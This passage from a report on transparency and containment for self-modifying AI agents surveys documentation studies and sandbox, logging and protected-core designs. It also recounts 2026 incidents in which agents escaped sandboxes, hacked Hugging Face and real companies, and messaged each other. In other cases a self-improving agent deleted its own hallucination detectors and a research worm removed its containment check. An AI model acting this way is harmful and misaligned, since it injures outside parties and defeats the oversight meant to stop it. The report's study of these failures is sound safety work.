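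*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports much higher figures. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, over 90% included evaluation metrics and roughly 60% named out-of-scope uses. This doesn't mean that evaluation sections became six times as common in three years, because the two studies used different categories and samples. The newer sample was tiny and covered a deliberate mix of models, while the older one included every card the team could find.

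### Agents and large models

Whittle is an agent, the type of system covered by *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, based on public documents and letters to the developers. Of the 1,350 entries, 227 (17%) were empty. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 (56%) were empty.

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system cards, which are long safety reports. The others had at most documents about the underlying model, from which a user can't learn what happens once a harness gives that model tools and memory. Only nine agents had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plentiful information about capabilities but limited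 information about safety.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, so a developer may have done the work without publishing it. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index covers finished, general-purpose products, so it would exclude Whittle. Staufer and colleagues think the earlier edition got more replies partly because it included academic agents, so university groups may be more forthcoming.

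The companies that train the largest models disclose less than their most open competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators, made others stricter and added four companies it had never scored. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to submit one.

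Some of the decline came from reduced disclosure, not from changes in the scoring rules. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues also looked at how companies report test results, the part of the index most relevant to a research prototype. Companies published many results but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a test score comes from memorization. Publishing weights did not guarantee good documentation. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all offer open models, averaged 30 on the index.

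### Available, working and reproduced

Outsiders often can't get the code and data needed to repeat an experiment. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a report on Stanford's annual AI Index, notes that developers released most of the models tracked in 2025 without their training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the description of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

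Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five public summaries of training data, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, and the Swiss model Apertus got top marks. The researchers found no summaries from the leading companies, which have far more money. The sample is very small, and the developers who had published by then were probably the most willing to do so.

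All these counts measure only availability. A public repository can contain a program that won't start, or one that runs but gives a different answer from the paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computing papers, has badges that distinguish these cases. sysartifacts' *Badges* gives definitions for three of the five badges, and the software-engineering conference FSE lists them all.

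| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put their artefacts in a public archive | Whether they work |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Reviewers found the artefacts documented, complete and possible to run | Whether a separate study would get the main results |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artefacts are also easy for other people to adapt | The same question |
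| Results Reproduced | Another team got the main results, partly with the authors' artefacts | Whether a fault in those artefacts caused the results |
| Results Replicated | Another team got the main results without the authors' artefacts | Whether they hold under other conditions |

An artefact can earn the Available badge without working, being correct or being documented, according to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*. POPL, a programming languages conference, gives the stricter Functional badge to artefacts that reviewers can use to check the paper's claims, and reserves the Reusable badge for those with features such as good installation instructions and examples beyond those in the paper.

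The two results badges are harder to earn in machine learning because someone has to run the experiment a second time. cTuning, which publishes instructions for artefact reviewers, warns that retraining a deep-learning model can take weeks or months, so reviewers may be unable to award Results Reproduced. A paper may therefore lack the badge only because nobody had time to repeat the experiment.

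Badges on older ACM papers are also easy to misread, because ACM later swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the rest of science (*Artifact Review and Badging*). ACM said it would update its web pages but not the papers themselves (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so a 2019 paper marked "Results Replicated" may have what ACM now calls "Results Reproduced".

Whittle's release could earn the Available badge for the starting agent and the edited logs. It would probably not earn Functional, because reviewers could not check the final score. Another group could aim for Results Reproduced by running its own 40 rounds, for about $3,000, and testing the resulting agent on similar tasks. If the new agent gained only five points, nobody would know whether the first group had made a mistake or had a lucky run.

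### When outsiders tested the AI Scientist

A developer's claims can be false even when the code is public and the documentation discusses limitations. In 2024 Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist, open-source software that the company said would "automate the entire research lifecycle". The software uses a language model to generate ideas, run experiments, write papers and review them.

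Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* that some of the AI Scientist's most enthusiastic reviewers had never run it. The three researchers installed it and asked for ways to save energy in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas, and the software produced ten more and then attempted experiments on all 12.

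| Sakana's claim | What Beel and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| It needs no human intervention "except for initial preparation" | Preparation included 15 hours of writing an experiment for the software to modify |
| It generates research ideas | It labelled all 12 ideas as new, though several were well known |
| It carries out experiments | Five of the 12 failed because of coding errors |
| It writes research papers | It wrote seven, of which four contained wrong or invented numbers |
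| It reviews papers with "near-human accuracy" | It rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although reviewers had accepted half of the ten |
| A paper costs about $15 | Each cost about $6 in model charges |

The claim about cost held up, at least for simple experiments and excluding people's time. The claim about human intervention is literally defensible but misleading. Beel and colleagues at first assumed that a written request would be enough, but they spent about 25 hours on the seven papers, plus five hours on installation.

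The claim of "near-human" reviewing held up worst. Of ten papers, the software accepted only one, which human reviewers had rejected. It must therefore have rejected all five that they had accepted (Beel and colleagues say four, which doesn't fit their other counts), so it agreed with them on four of the ten. Ten papers are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, and human reviewers often disagree with one another, but the result doesn't support the claim.

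Some of the experiments that ran were no more reliable than those that failed. In one, the software was supposed to try four values of a setting but used the same value every time. It also didn't rerun the method it was comparing against, and the paper reported an improvement that the new method, by design, could not have produced. Another paper presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up.

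Sakana acknowledged that its software had "occasional flaws" and described further limitations in its paper. Both disclosures would have counted in its favor in a survey of documentation. But four out of seven generated papers contained wrong numbers, which is more than "occasional", and outsiders learned this only by running the software and comparing the generated papers with the experiments.

Beel and colleagues acknowledge most of their evaluation's limits. They used one small dataset, one field and one template. A third-year undergraduate with basic knowledge of machine learning did the practical work, using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A more experienced user might have had fewer failures. Beel and colleagues published their code and computing environment, so others can check how much these choices mattered.

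Sakana has since changed the design. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes the first version as a sequence of four stages and the second as a tree search, in which the software can explore several branches of an experiment. Sakana's claims also seem to have become more modest. In the title of its paper on the second version, cited in *Position* (2026), Sakana claims only "workshop-level" discovery, and workshops usually accept less finished work than main conferences do.

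The failure rates from 2025 apply only to the first version. A new design might make invented numbers rarer, but someone would have to repeat the test to establish that, because a description of the design isn't enough. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* still repeats the original claim that the first version is "fully autonomous", even though the same passage mentions that it starts from an initial codebase.

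### Does documentation change what users do?

There is very little evidence that it does. The most direct test comes from Liang, Rajani and colleagues, who added detailed cards to 42 popular models whose existing cards were very short or missing. A member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote them, at about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It also tracked 92 similar models that received no new card, to allow for changes that affected every model. The estimated effect is

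(change for models with new cards) − (change for the other models).

Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the other models, an estimated difference of −0.2 percentage points, or practically nothing. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% range 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues suggest that American Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads. Chance seems at least as likely, since a few models could easily sway the average of such a small batch. Together, the two results are compatible with a modest benefit or none.

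Downloads are also a poor measure of whether documentation protects anybody. A card that clearly explained a model's weaknesses might reduce downloads by deterring people who would have misused the model, and that would be a success. The experiment did not measure whether users read the limitations, avoided unsuitable uses or took more care.

For Whittle, the most important behaviour is running the agent in a disposable virtual machine, as the notice advises. The group could test whether the notice encourages this by asking 40 programmers to try the starting agent, giving the notice to a random half, and counting how many in each half set up the virtual machine before running the agent.

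## How is an experiment that modifies itself contained?

In its notice, the Whittle group tells strangers to run the agent in a disposable virtual machine. The group needed the same protection during its own 40 rounds, because nobody could predict how Whittle would change its tools. Containment means technical limits on what an experiment can reach or change, enforced by something outside the experiment. Unlike most software, a program that rewrites itself may rewrite any limit it can reach, so even strict limits offer little protection if they are within its reach.

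### Why the limits have to be out of reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, shows how a badly placed check can fail. In a test separate from the coding benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce false tool reports, in which a model claims to have used a tool it never ran. They used markers to detect these reports, but the system removed the markers. A version without them could score well whether or not its reports were true.

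This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search favours versions with high scores, and deleting a detector can be easier than fixing the fault it detects. Since the system could edit the markers, it was likely to change them sooner or later. Ganesan avoids this problem in the Infinity Machine, his self-modifying research agent, by having a separate program record every tool call, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its tools.

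Guan and colleagues, who built the AI-directed computer worm, turned the principle into a design rule that enforcement must be in "a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". A privilege domain is a level of control over a computer. For example, an agent with full control of a virtual machine may still have no control over the host computer that runs it. The worm's designers had not asked it to improve its own code, but it sometimes rewrote that code after failing to attack a machine or copy itself. The rule therefore applies to any agent that can edit its own files, even one that isn't described as self-improving.

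Following the rule means dividing the system into a protected core and an editable part. The core, which Ganesan calls the kernel, holds the scoring, the limits and the records, and the system can't change it. Ganesan puts anything an agent may legitimately want to change in the editable part, and anything that would let it change its own grade in the core. Zhang and colleagues mention, as an option for future work, a similar unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

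It isn't always obvious which parts of its own setup an experiment should be allowed to modify. Whittle changed the program that runs its tests, which is fine as long as Whittle uses that program only to check its own work. If the group had also used the program to calculate the score, an edit that counted crashed tests as passes could have raised Whittle's score from 30 to 45 without improving its programming.

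### The layers and the failures they address

No single limit covers every failure, so researchers use several together.

| Layer | How it works | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sandbox | Each run starts in a new isolated environment | Damage to the host, and leftovers from one run that affect another |
| Default-deny network | The host blocks every connection that the researchers have not listed | Attacks on outside systems, leaks of private data, and answers copied from the web |
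| Read-only files | The agent can read certain files but cannot write to them | Changes to tasks, reference data or the original code |
| Hidden test data | The agent never receives the items that decide its score | Versions that exploit or memorise the visible tests |
| Spending and time limits | An outside program stops the run at a set cost or time | Endless loops and large bills |
| Outside logging | A program that the agent cannot edit records what happens | Missing or false records |
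| Lineage with rollback | The researchers keep each version and a note of its parent | Bad edits that nobody notices until later |
| Human approval | A person must agree before certain changes take effect | Edits that pass the automatic checks for the wrong reason |

Sandboxes vary in strength. A container shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let an agent escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, and the processor helps keep its memory separate. Guan and colleagues chose virtual machines because their worm was meant to gain full control of the computers it attacked. Ganesan uses containers on his own machine or sandboxes rented from a cloud company. This seems reasonable for agents that search for mathematical objects, but it would be too weak for agents that practise breaking into computers.

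Each run also needs its own sandbox. Two of Ganesan's autonomous jobs started in the same second and ended up sharing a folder. He cancelled both and added a random suffix to the name of every later session.

Network restrictions can change during an experiment. Ganesan leaves the network off by default, but in autonomous mode he turns it on for the agent that chooses a problem and the agent that audits the choice, since both need to read published work. The agents that search for a solution stay offline.

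Making a file read-only protects it from edits, but an agent can still study it for loopholes. Ganesan found that his agents could game any scorer they could read. The Infinity Machine therefore keeps its protected scoring programs, hidden data and passwords out of the agents' sandboxes, and scores each solution in a second sandbox that the agent never enters.

Hidden data can lose its value through repeated use, as with the second set of tasks in Self-Harness. To avoid this, a system can use training tasks to develop versions, validation tasks to choose among them, and test tasks only for the final result. Hidden data also does not help when the scoring rule itself is faulty. For problems with an exact check, the Infinity Machine's "hidden" score comes from running the same check again, so a trick that exploits a flaw in the check will pass both times.

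Spending limits have to be checked during a run, because a check between runs can come too late to prevent overspending. One of Ganesan's agents ran for 40 minutes and cost $7.15, which brought the session's total to $13.88 on a $10 budget. He then set a default cap of $4 per run, which the protected core now checks before each call to the model.

Outside logging matters because an agent can edit any log it writes. The worm's logging program was part of the worm's own code, so Guan and colleagues also used a separate script after each experiment to check every machine for physical traces of the worm and the level of control it had gained. People can leave gaps in the record too. An outside program that logged every change to Whittle's files, including changes by the researchers, would have recorded the repair in round 12 and the restart in round 27.

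Rollback makes the experiment safer and also helps its search for better agents. Any version in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive may become the parent of a new one. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that had scored lower than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a poor edit made later progress harder. But rollback restores only files. It can't undo a sent email or a charge, so the experiment still needs the network and spending limits.

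Human approval is the slowest layer, but it is sometimes practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new versions in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, and one person could have read that many edits if they were short. Ganesan asks for approval only when an edit produces a suspiciously large gain or an agent proposes a new scoring program. In autonomous mode, automatic checks replace human approval of new scoring programs, and these checks let through the sorting task with the reversed score.

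### What may change and what stays fixed

Researchers disagree on how large the protected core should be. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) leaves that procedure to the designers but gives the agent more evidence to work with.

| System | What the system may change | What stays fixed |
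|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code, including its tools and way of working | The model, the archive, the choice of parents and the step that suggests what to improve |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for proposing and making changes | The model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The model, the test tasks, the search rules and the three kinds of edit |
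| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, stored advice and the procedure for proposing changes | The scoring, hidden data, spending limits, version history and the gate that judges each edit |

The case for a smaller core is that fixed parts can hold a system back. *Hyperagents* compared a system that could edit its own improvement procedure with a version in which that procedure was fixed. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the best agents reached a median score of 0.710 on the test papers over five runs with the editable procedure, and 0.0 with the fixed one. When the task was to write the reward rules that train a simulated robot, the median was 0.372 with the editable procedure and 0.213 with the fixed one.

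The first comparison overstates the benefit. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. The robot task, where the starting agent scored 0.060, gives a better idea of the benefit.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also write that a fully self-referential system should, in principle, be able to modify its evaluation. Their results don't support going that far, because they achieved all of these gains with the evaluation fixed. Unlike editing the improvement procedure, which changes how the system looks for better versions, editing the evaluation would change what counts as better, so researchers could learn very little from a rising score. Letting the system modify how it chooses parents is less dangerous, and the team has begun to experiment with this.

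An editable improvement procedure carries its own risk. The team used hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics tasks to produce agents that grade mathematics. The transferred hyperagents produced much better graders than the starting one did, and nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure. If useful changes to that procedure can carry over to a new field, harmful ones probably can too.

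The Mendel Gödel Machine raises a different problem, concerning lineage. It makes three kinds of edit. The first responds to one failure by one agent, which is the usual method. The second compares one agent's behaviour on several tasks to look for a recurring weakness. The third compares two agents from different lineages on the same task, then has an agent that failed the task adapt something useful from the other's approach. With these edits, Liu and colleagues raised the score of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the Polyglot programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.3%, changing only the code around the model.

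After the third kind of edit, the new version joins the lineage of the agent that received the change. The idea came from the other lineage, so someone tracing a flaw through parents alone could miss its source. The record should name both agents and the task on which the system compared them.

Authors also need to state exactly what the system is allowed to modify. In the main text of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, the system can modify only its own Python code, but the ethics statement gives the scope as "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses". Taken literally, that would let the agent edit the programs that score it. This is probably loose wording, since the rest of the paper treats evaluation as a separate stage, but a list of editable files would have removed the ambiguity.

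### One edit through the Infinity Machine's gate

The Infinity Machine has an unusually explicit procedure for judging changes to itself. A model called the meta agent studies recent runs and proposes one edit. It also gives its evidence, the cause of the weakness the edit is meant to fix, and the improvements it predicts. The protected core first checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all of them editable, and that every protected file is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

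The core then tests the edited version on two sets of small programming tasks. The held-in set has three tasks: reading a common data format, planning a route and colouring a graph. The held-out set has two: merging intervals and packing bins. Let h and k be the current version's scores on the two sets, and c its cost. If the edited version has scores h′ and k′ and cost c′, it must satisfy

h′ ≥ h − 0.03, k′ ≥ k − 0.03 and c′ ≤ 1.5c.

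An edit that meets these conditions takes effect unless it has gained more than 0.3, in which case it waits for a person to review it. Suppose an invented edit gives the following results:

| Measure | Current version | Edited version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in score | 0.62 | 0.70 | Passes, with a gain of 0.08 |
| Held-out score | 0.58 | 0.57 | Passes, because the fall of 0.01 is within 0.03 |
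| Cost, relative to the current version | 1.0 | 1.3 | Passes, because it is below 1.5 |

The edit takes effect without review because its largest gain is well below 0.3. If it had cost 1.6 times as much, the gate would have rejected it even with the same scores. The gate would also have rejected it if the held-out score had fallen by 0.04, to 0.54. If the held-in score had risen by 0.33, to 0.95, the gate would have sent the edit to a person, because such a sudden gain may mean that the agent has found a fault in the scoring.

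Self-Harness, which accepts an edit only if neither score falls, would have rejected the original edit because one score fell by 0.01. Ganesan's tolerance makes sense because a model can get slightly different scores on the same tasks from one run to the next. But his gate runs each task only once. If the held-out score is the average of its two tasks, a chance drop of slightly more than 0.06 on one of them is enough for the gate to reject a good edit.

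Small losses can also build up, because the gate compares each edit only with the version it would replace. If ten edits in a row each raise the score on the tasks the system learns from (held-in) by 0.03 and lower the held-out score by the same amount, every edit passes. Yet the held-in score rises from 0.62 to 0.92 and the held-out score falls from 0.58 to 0.28, which a held-out set is meant to prevent. Costs can build up in the same way. Three edits that each add the maximum 50% make the system about 3.4 times as expensive (1.5³ = 3.375). Comparing each edit with the original version as well would catch both problems.

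The review threshold seems too high to catch most cheating. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 0.20 to 0.50 on SWE-bench over 80 iterations, and even a single edit that produced the entire gain would not have exceeded the threshold. When the gate judged the advice that the Infinity Machine had written for itself, the current version already scored 0.927 on the held-in tasks and 1.000 on the held-out tasks. No edit could have gained more than 0.073, so the review rule could not have applied. The gate's one rejection, on cost, shows that it can stop an expensive edit, but nobody has yet tested whether it can stop a deceptive one.

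### How the worm study contained its agent

Guan and colleagues had more reason than most to expect an attack on their limits, since they had built an agent to take over computers. They ran it only inside virtual machines and added four layers outside them:

1. The host blocked all traffic from the virtual machines except for the kinds that the team had listed.
2. A server with saved copies of software packages answered download requests. The worm could install what it needed, as it might on a real network, without reaching the internet.
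3. The team blocked outgoing internet connections from its own servers, in case traffic got past the first two layers.
4. A service on the host had to issue a permit before any copy of the worm could start.

The fourth layer was a check that protected against a mistake by the researchers, such as starting the worm on a laptop outside the sandbox. Guan and colleagues don't count it as a security boundary, because anybody with the code can remove it, and the worm itself did so on several occasions. Part of the check ran inside the worm's code and at first wrongly stopped new copies on some operating systems. The copy that had created them found the file responsible, deleted the faulty part and tried again. The worm also edited a list of machines it was not supposed to attack. The outer network limits held in both cases, and the team reports no breach of containment.

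The team also monitored the limits themselves. A program on the host checked that the containment rules were still in place, and if any were missing, the permit service blocked new copies from starting. Another program checked for one important network setting every minute and restored it if it was missing. These checks guard against containment weakening over time because somebody changes a server for an unrelated reason and leaves a gap.

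In one run, the team accidentally packaged the worm with a settings file that contained administrators' passwords for the test network. None of the four layers was meant to prevent this. The worm found the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down its copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. The damage stayed inside the experiment because the passwords didn't work anywhere else. The team left the run out of its main results.

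Researchers should therefore check what they put into a sandbox as carefully as they check what they release from it. The missed copy also suggests that it's better to stop an experiment by having the host switch off every virtual machine at once, which doesn't depend on finding each copy of the agent.

Some risk remained, because an agent might have escaped through an unknown flaw in the virtual-machine software, and five of the 33 target machines had direct access to graphics processors, which weakens their isolation. After the experiments, the team also found a minor gap in one of its network rules and recommended a stricter rule for future work. The account is candid, but it comes entirely from the people who built the system. They have promised to document their containment practices publicly, which would let other specialists look for gaps the team missed.

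### Publishing code that modifies itself

A team that publishes self-modifying code is partly responsible for future versions that it can't inspect, but it can publish the code with limits already in place. Zhang and colleagues planned to release the Darwin Gödel Machine with a sandbox by default and clear documentation of its intended use. They also planned to leave out any component that gives the agent elevated access to a computer, and to remove keys and other sensitive text from the logs.

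A contained default means that the simplest command in the instructions starts the program inside the sandbox, with restricted network access and a low spending limit. Users who want fewer limits should have to change a setting. The program can also refuse to start if it doesn't detect the sandbox, as the worm did. These protections help prevent careless use but not deliberate misuse, because users can remove them.

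The package should include a test of the sandbox's limits to run before the agent makes its first edit. A short script inside the sandbox could try to open a forbidden website, overwrite a protected file and exceed the time limit. If any attempt succeeds, the sandbox isn't working.

The logs should state which program recorded them and whether the agent could have changed them. For each version, the lineage needs to give:

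- its parent, and any other version that supplied an idea
- the exact change and the reason for it
- the scores before and after, with the cost
- who or what approved the change
- any repair or restart by a person

Publishing a full lineage can conflict with a decision to withhold part of the work. If the Whittle group publishes the starting agent and the code of every successful change, readers can apply the changes in order and rebuild the final agent, which the group is still withholding because of the risk of misuse. The group said in its draft notice that the logs record Whittle's changes to its tools, so it has to resolve this conflict before the release. It could replace the code of the later changes with a description and score for each one. Readers could not check those changes, but the group would keep control of the final agent.

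The documentation also needs a warning that a new version normally starts as a copy of its parent, so it inherits the parent's mistakes along with its improvements. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify the problem over successive generations. A high score doesn't rule this out, because an edit can do harm that the benchmark doesn't measure.

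Suppose in round 8 Whittle changed its search tool so that the tool also read files outside the project folder. None of the 100 tasks would have exposed the fault, because the test machine had no private files to find. Every version built on round 8 would have the fault, including the final agent. If the group then repaired only the final agent, anyone who continued the experiment from round 20 would bring the fault back.

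With a lineage, the group can find every affected version and mark it. It can't do this for versions that other people have produced on their own computers, so those people need the warning when they download the code:

> Each version of Whittle inherits the edits of earlier versions, including mistakes our tests did not detect. If you find a flaw, look for it in every descendant of the version that introduced it. Review the starting version before you let Whittle modify itself again, and run it only in the supplied sandbox.

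## What have containment failures shown?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, each reported that models had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems. All the attacks happened during hacking exercises that researchers had set to measure what the models could do. None of the models was modifying its own harness, and they ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. But the researchers relied on a sandbox, a restricted network and some instructions, the same kinds of limits that a group like Whittle's relies on.

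### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In its technical report on the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI describes sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could still install software through an internal service that held copies of public packages. Many sandboxes shared this service, and it could reach the internet. Agents used it to leave one another messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it. The failed assumption was that blocking the direct connection would keep the agents offline.

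The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

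Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 20 July, nine days after the breach began, OpenAI's staff were investigating a separate alert when they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitors noticed | What happened next |
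|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An agent was scanning the research network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaws, and tests resumed on 7 July |
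| 19 July | Accounts linked to the package service were behaving unusually | Staff stopped ExploitGym and investigated |

The early July repair held for nearly two days before agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Staff had treated the problem as a fault in one service, and the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know how much the agents were communicating. The response to the 27 June alert is more troubling, because the monitoring worked and people traced the activity to the right test but then let it run.

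OpenAI has since removed the package service from its research sandboxes and put the sandboxes inside virtual machines. It has also expanded its use of models to monitor agents' actions and written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but a good result was to be expected because OpenAI had already studied the incident.

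### The September failure and the new controls

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new urgency to the breach and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

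The stronger controls failed the next month. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI then paused training again.

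Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. A virtual machine is probably the strongest containment most small groups will use, so the escapes are a good reason not to rely on one alone.

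On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The software that runs the model checks each job's authorisation before producing output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that OpenAI put the check there because researchers' code changes too often to hold critical protections. This applies the principle of a protected core to a whole company. If Control Room fails, every request for output is refused.

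CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. It also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. Control Room would have helped in September, when staff had an alert but no automatic stop, though not on 27 June, when staff decided to let the run continue.

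Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop programs that the model has already started elsewhere. In July the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Control Room could have prevented the agents from writing more commands, but somebody at Hugging Face would still have had to remove the program.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

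OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents, all in test environments built by one outside partner. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it had no internet access, and Anthropic assumed the same, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It generally reviewed only a sample of the records after such tests.

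In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic described all four in September.

| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Passwords in the exercise gave it access to the real internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used a leaked password to enter a security company's database |
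| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company, and in the most aggressive run downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's information |

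Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human messages. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models while it wrote rules for its partners. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and the partner must check this before every evaluation. The model should first try to escape under close human supervision. The partner should confirm that each task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). A monitor must be able to end the run if the model leaves the agreed scope. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

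### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test seems to have relied on the mistaken assumption that a connected model would keep to its task. Anthropic describes the case only briefly and does not say how the institute discovered the actions or how long they lasted. According to a headline linked from Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the institute counted 19 instances of attempted attacks, involving Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

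Anthropic has since said that when a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, it will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. It also plans to analyse the institute's records.

The three organisations' environments failed in different ways, so they needed different checks.

| Environment | Would a connection test before the run have revealed the problem? | What else it needed |
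|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes in July, whose isolation the agents defeated | No, because the direct connection was blocked | Separate layers of defence, and limits on every service the sandboxes could reach |
| Anthropic's evaluations, wrongly believed to be offline | Probably, if the test had covered every machine and password in the exercise | A monitor that could stop the run when the test was wrong |
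| The AI Security Institute's test, deliberately online | No, because the connection was intended | A clear list of permitted targets, and somebody able to halt the run |

The test script suggested for Whittle's release, which tries to open a forbidden website from inside the sandbox, would therefore catch only simple mistakes. The sandbox could pass this test and still leave the agent another way out.

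### Were these operational errors?

One view is that the incidents were mainly failures of ordinary computer security. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that instructions and policies can't make up for weak infrastructure. Anthropic initially took a similar view of its own incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, and it still believes proper isolation would have prevented them.

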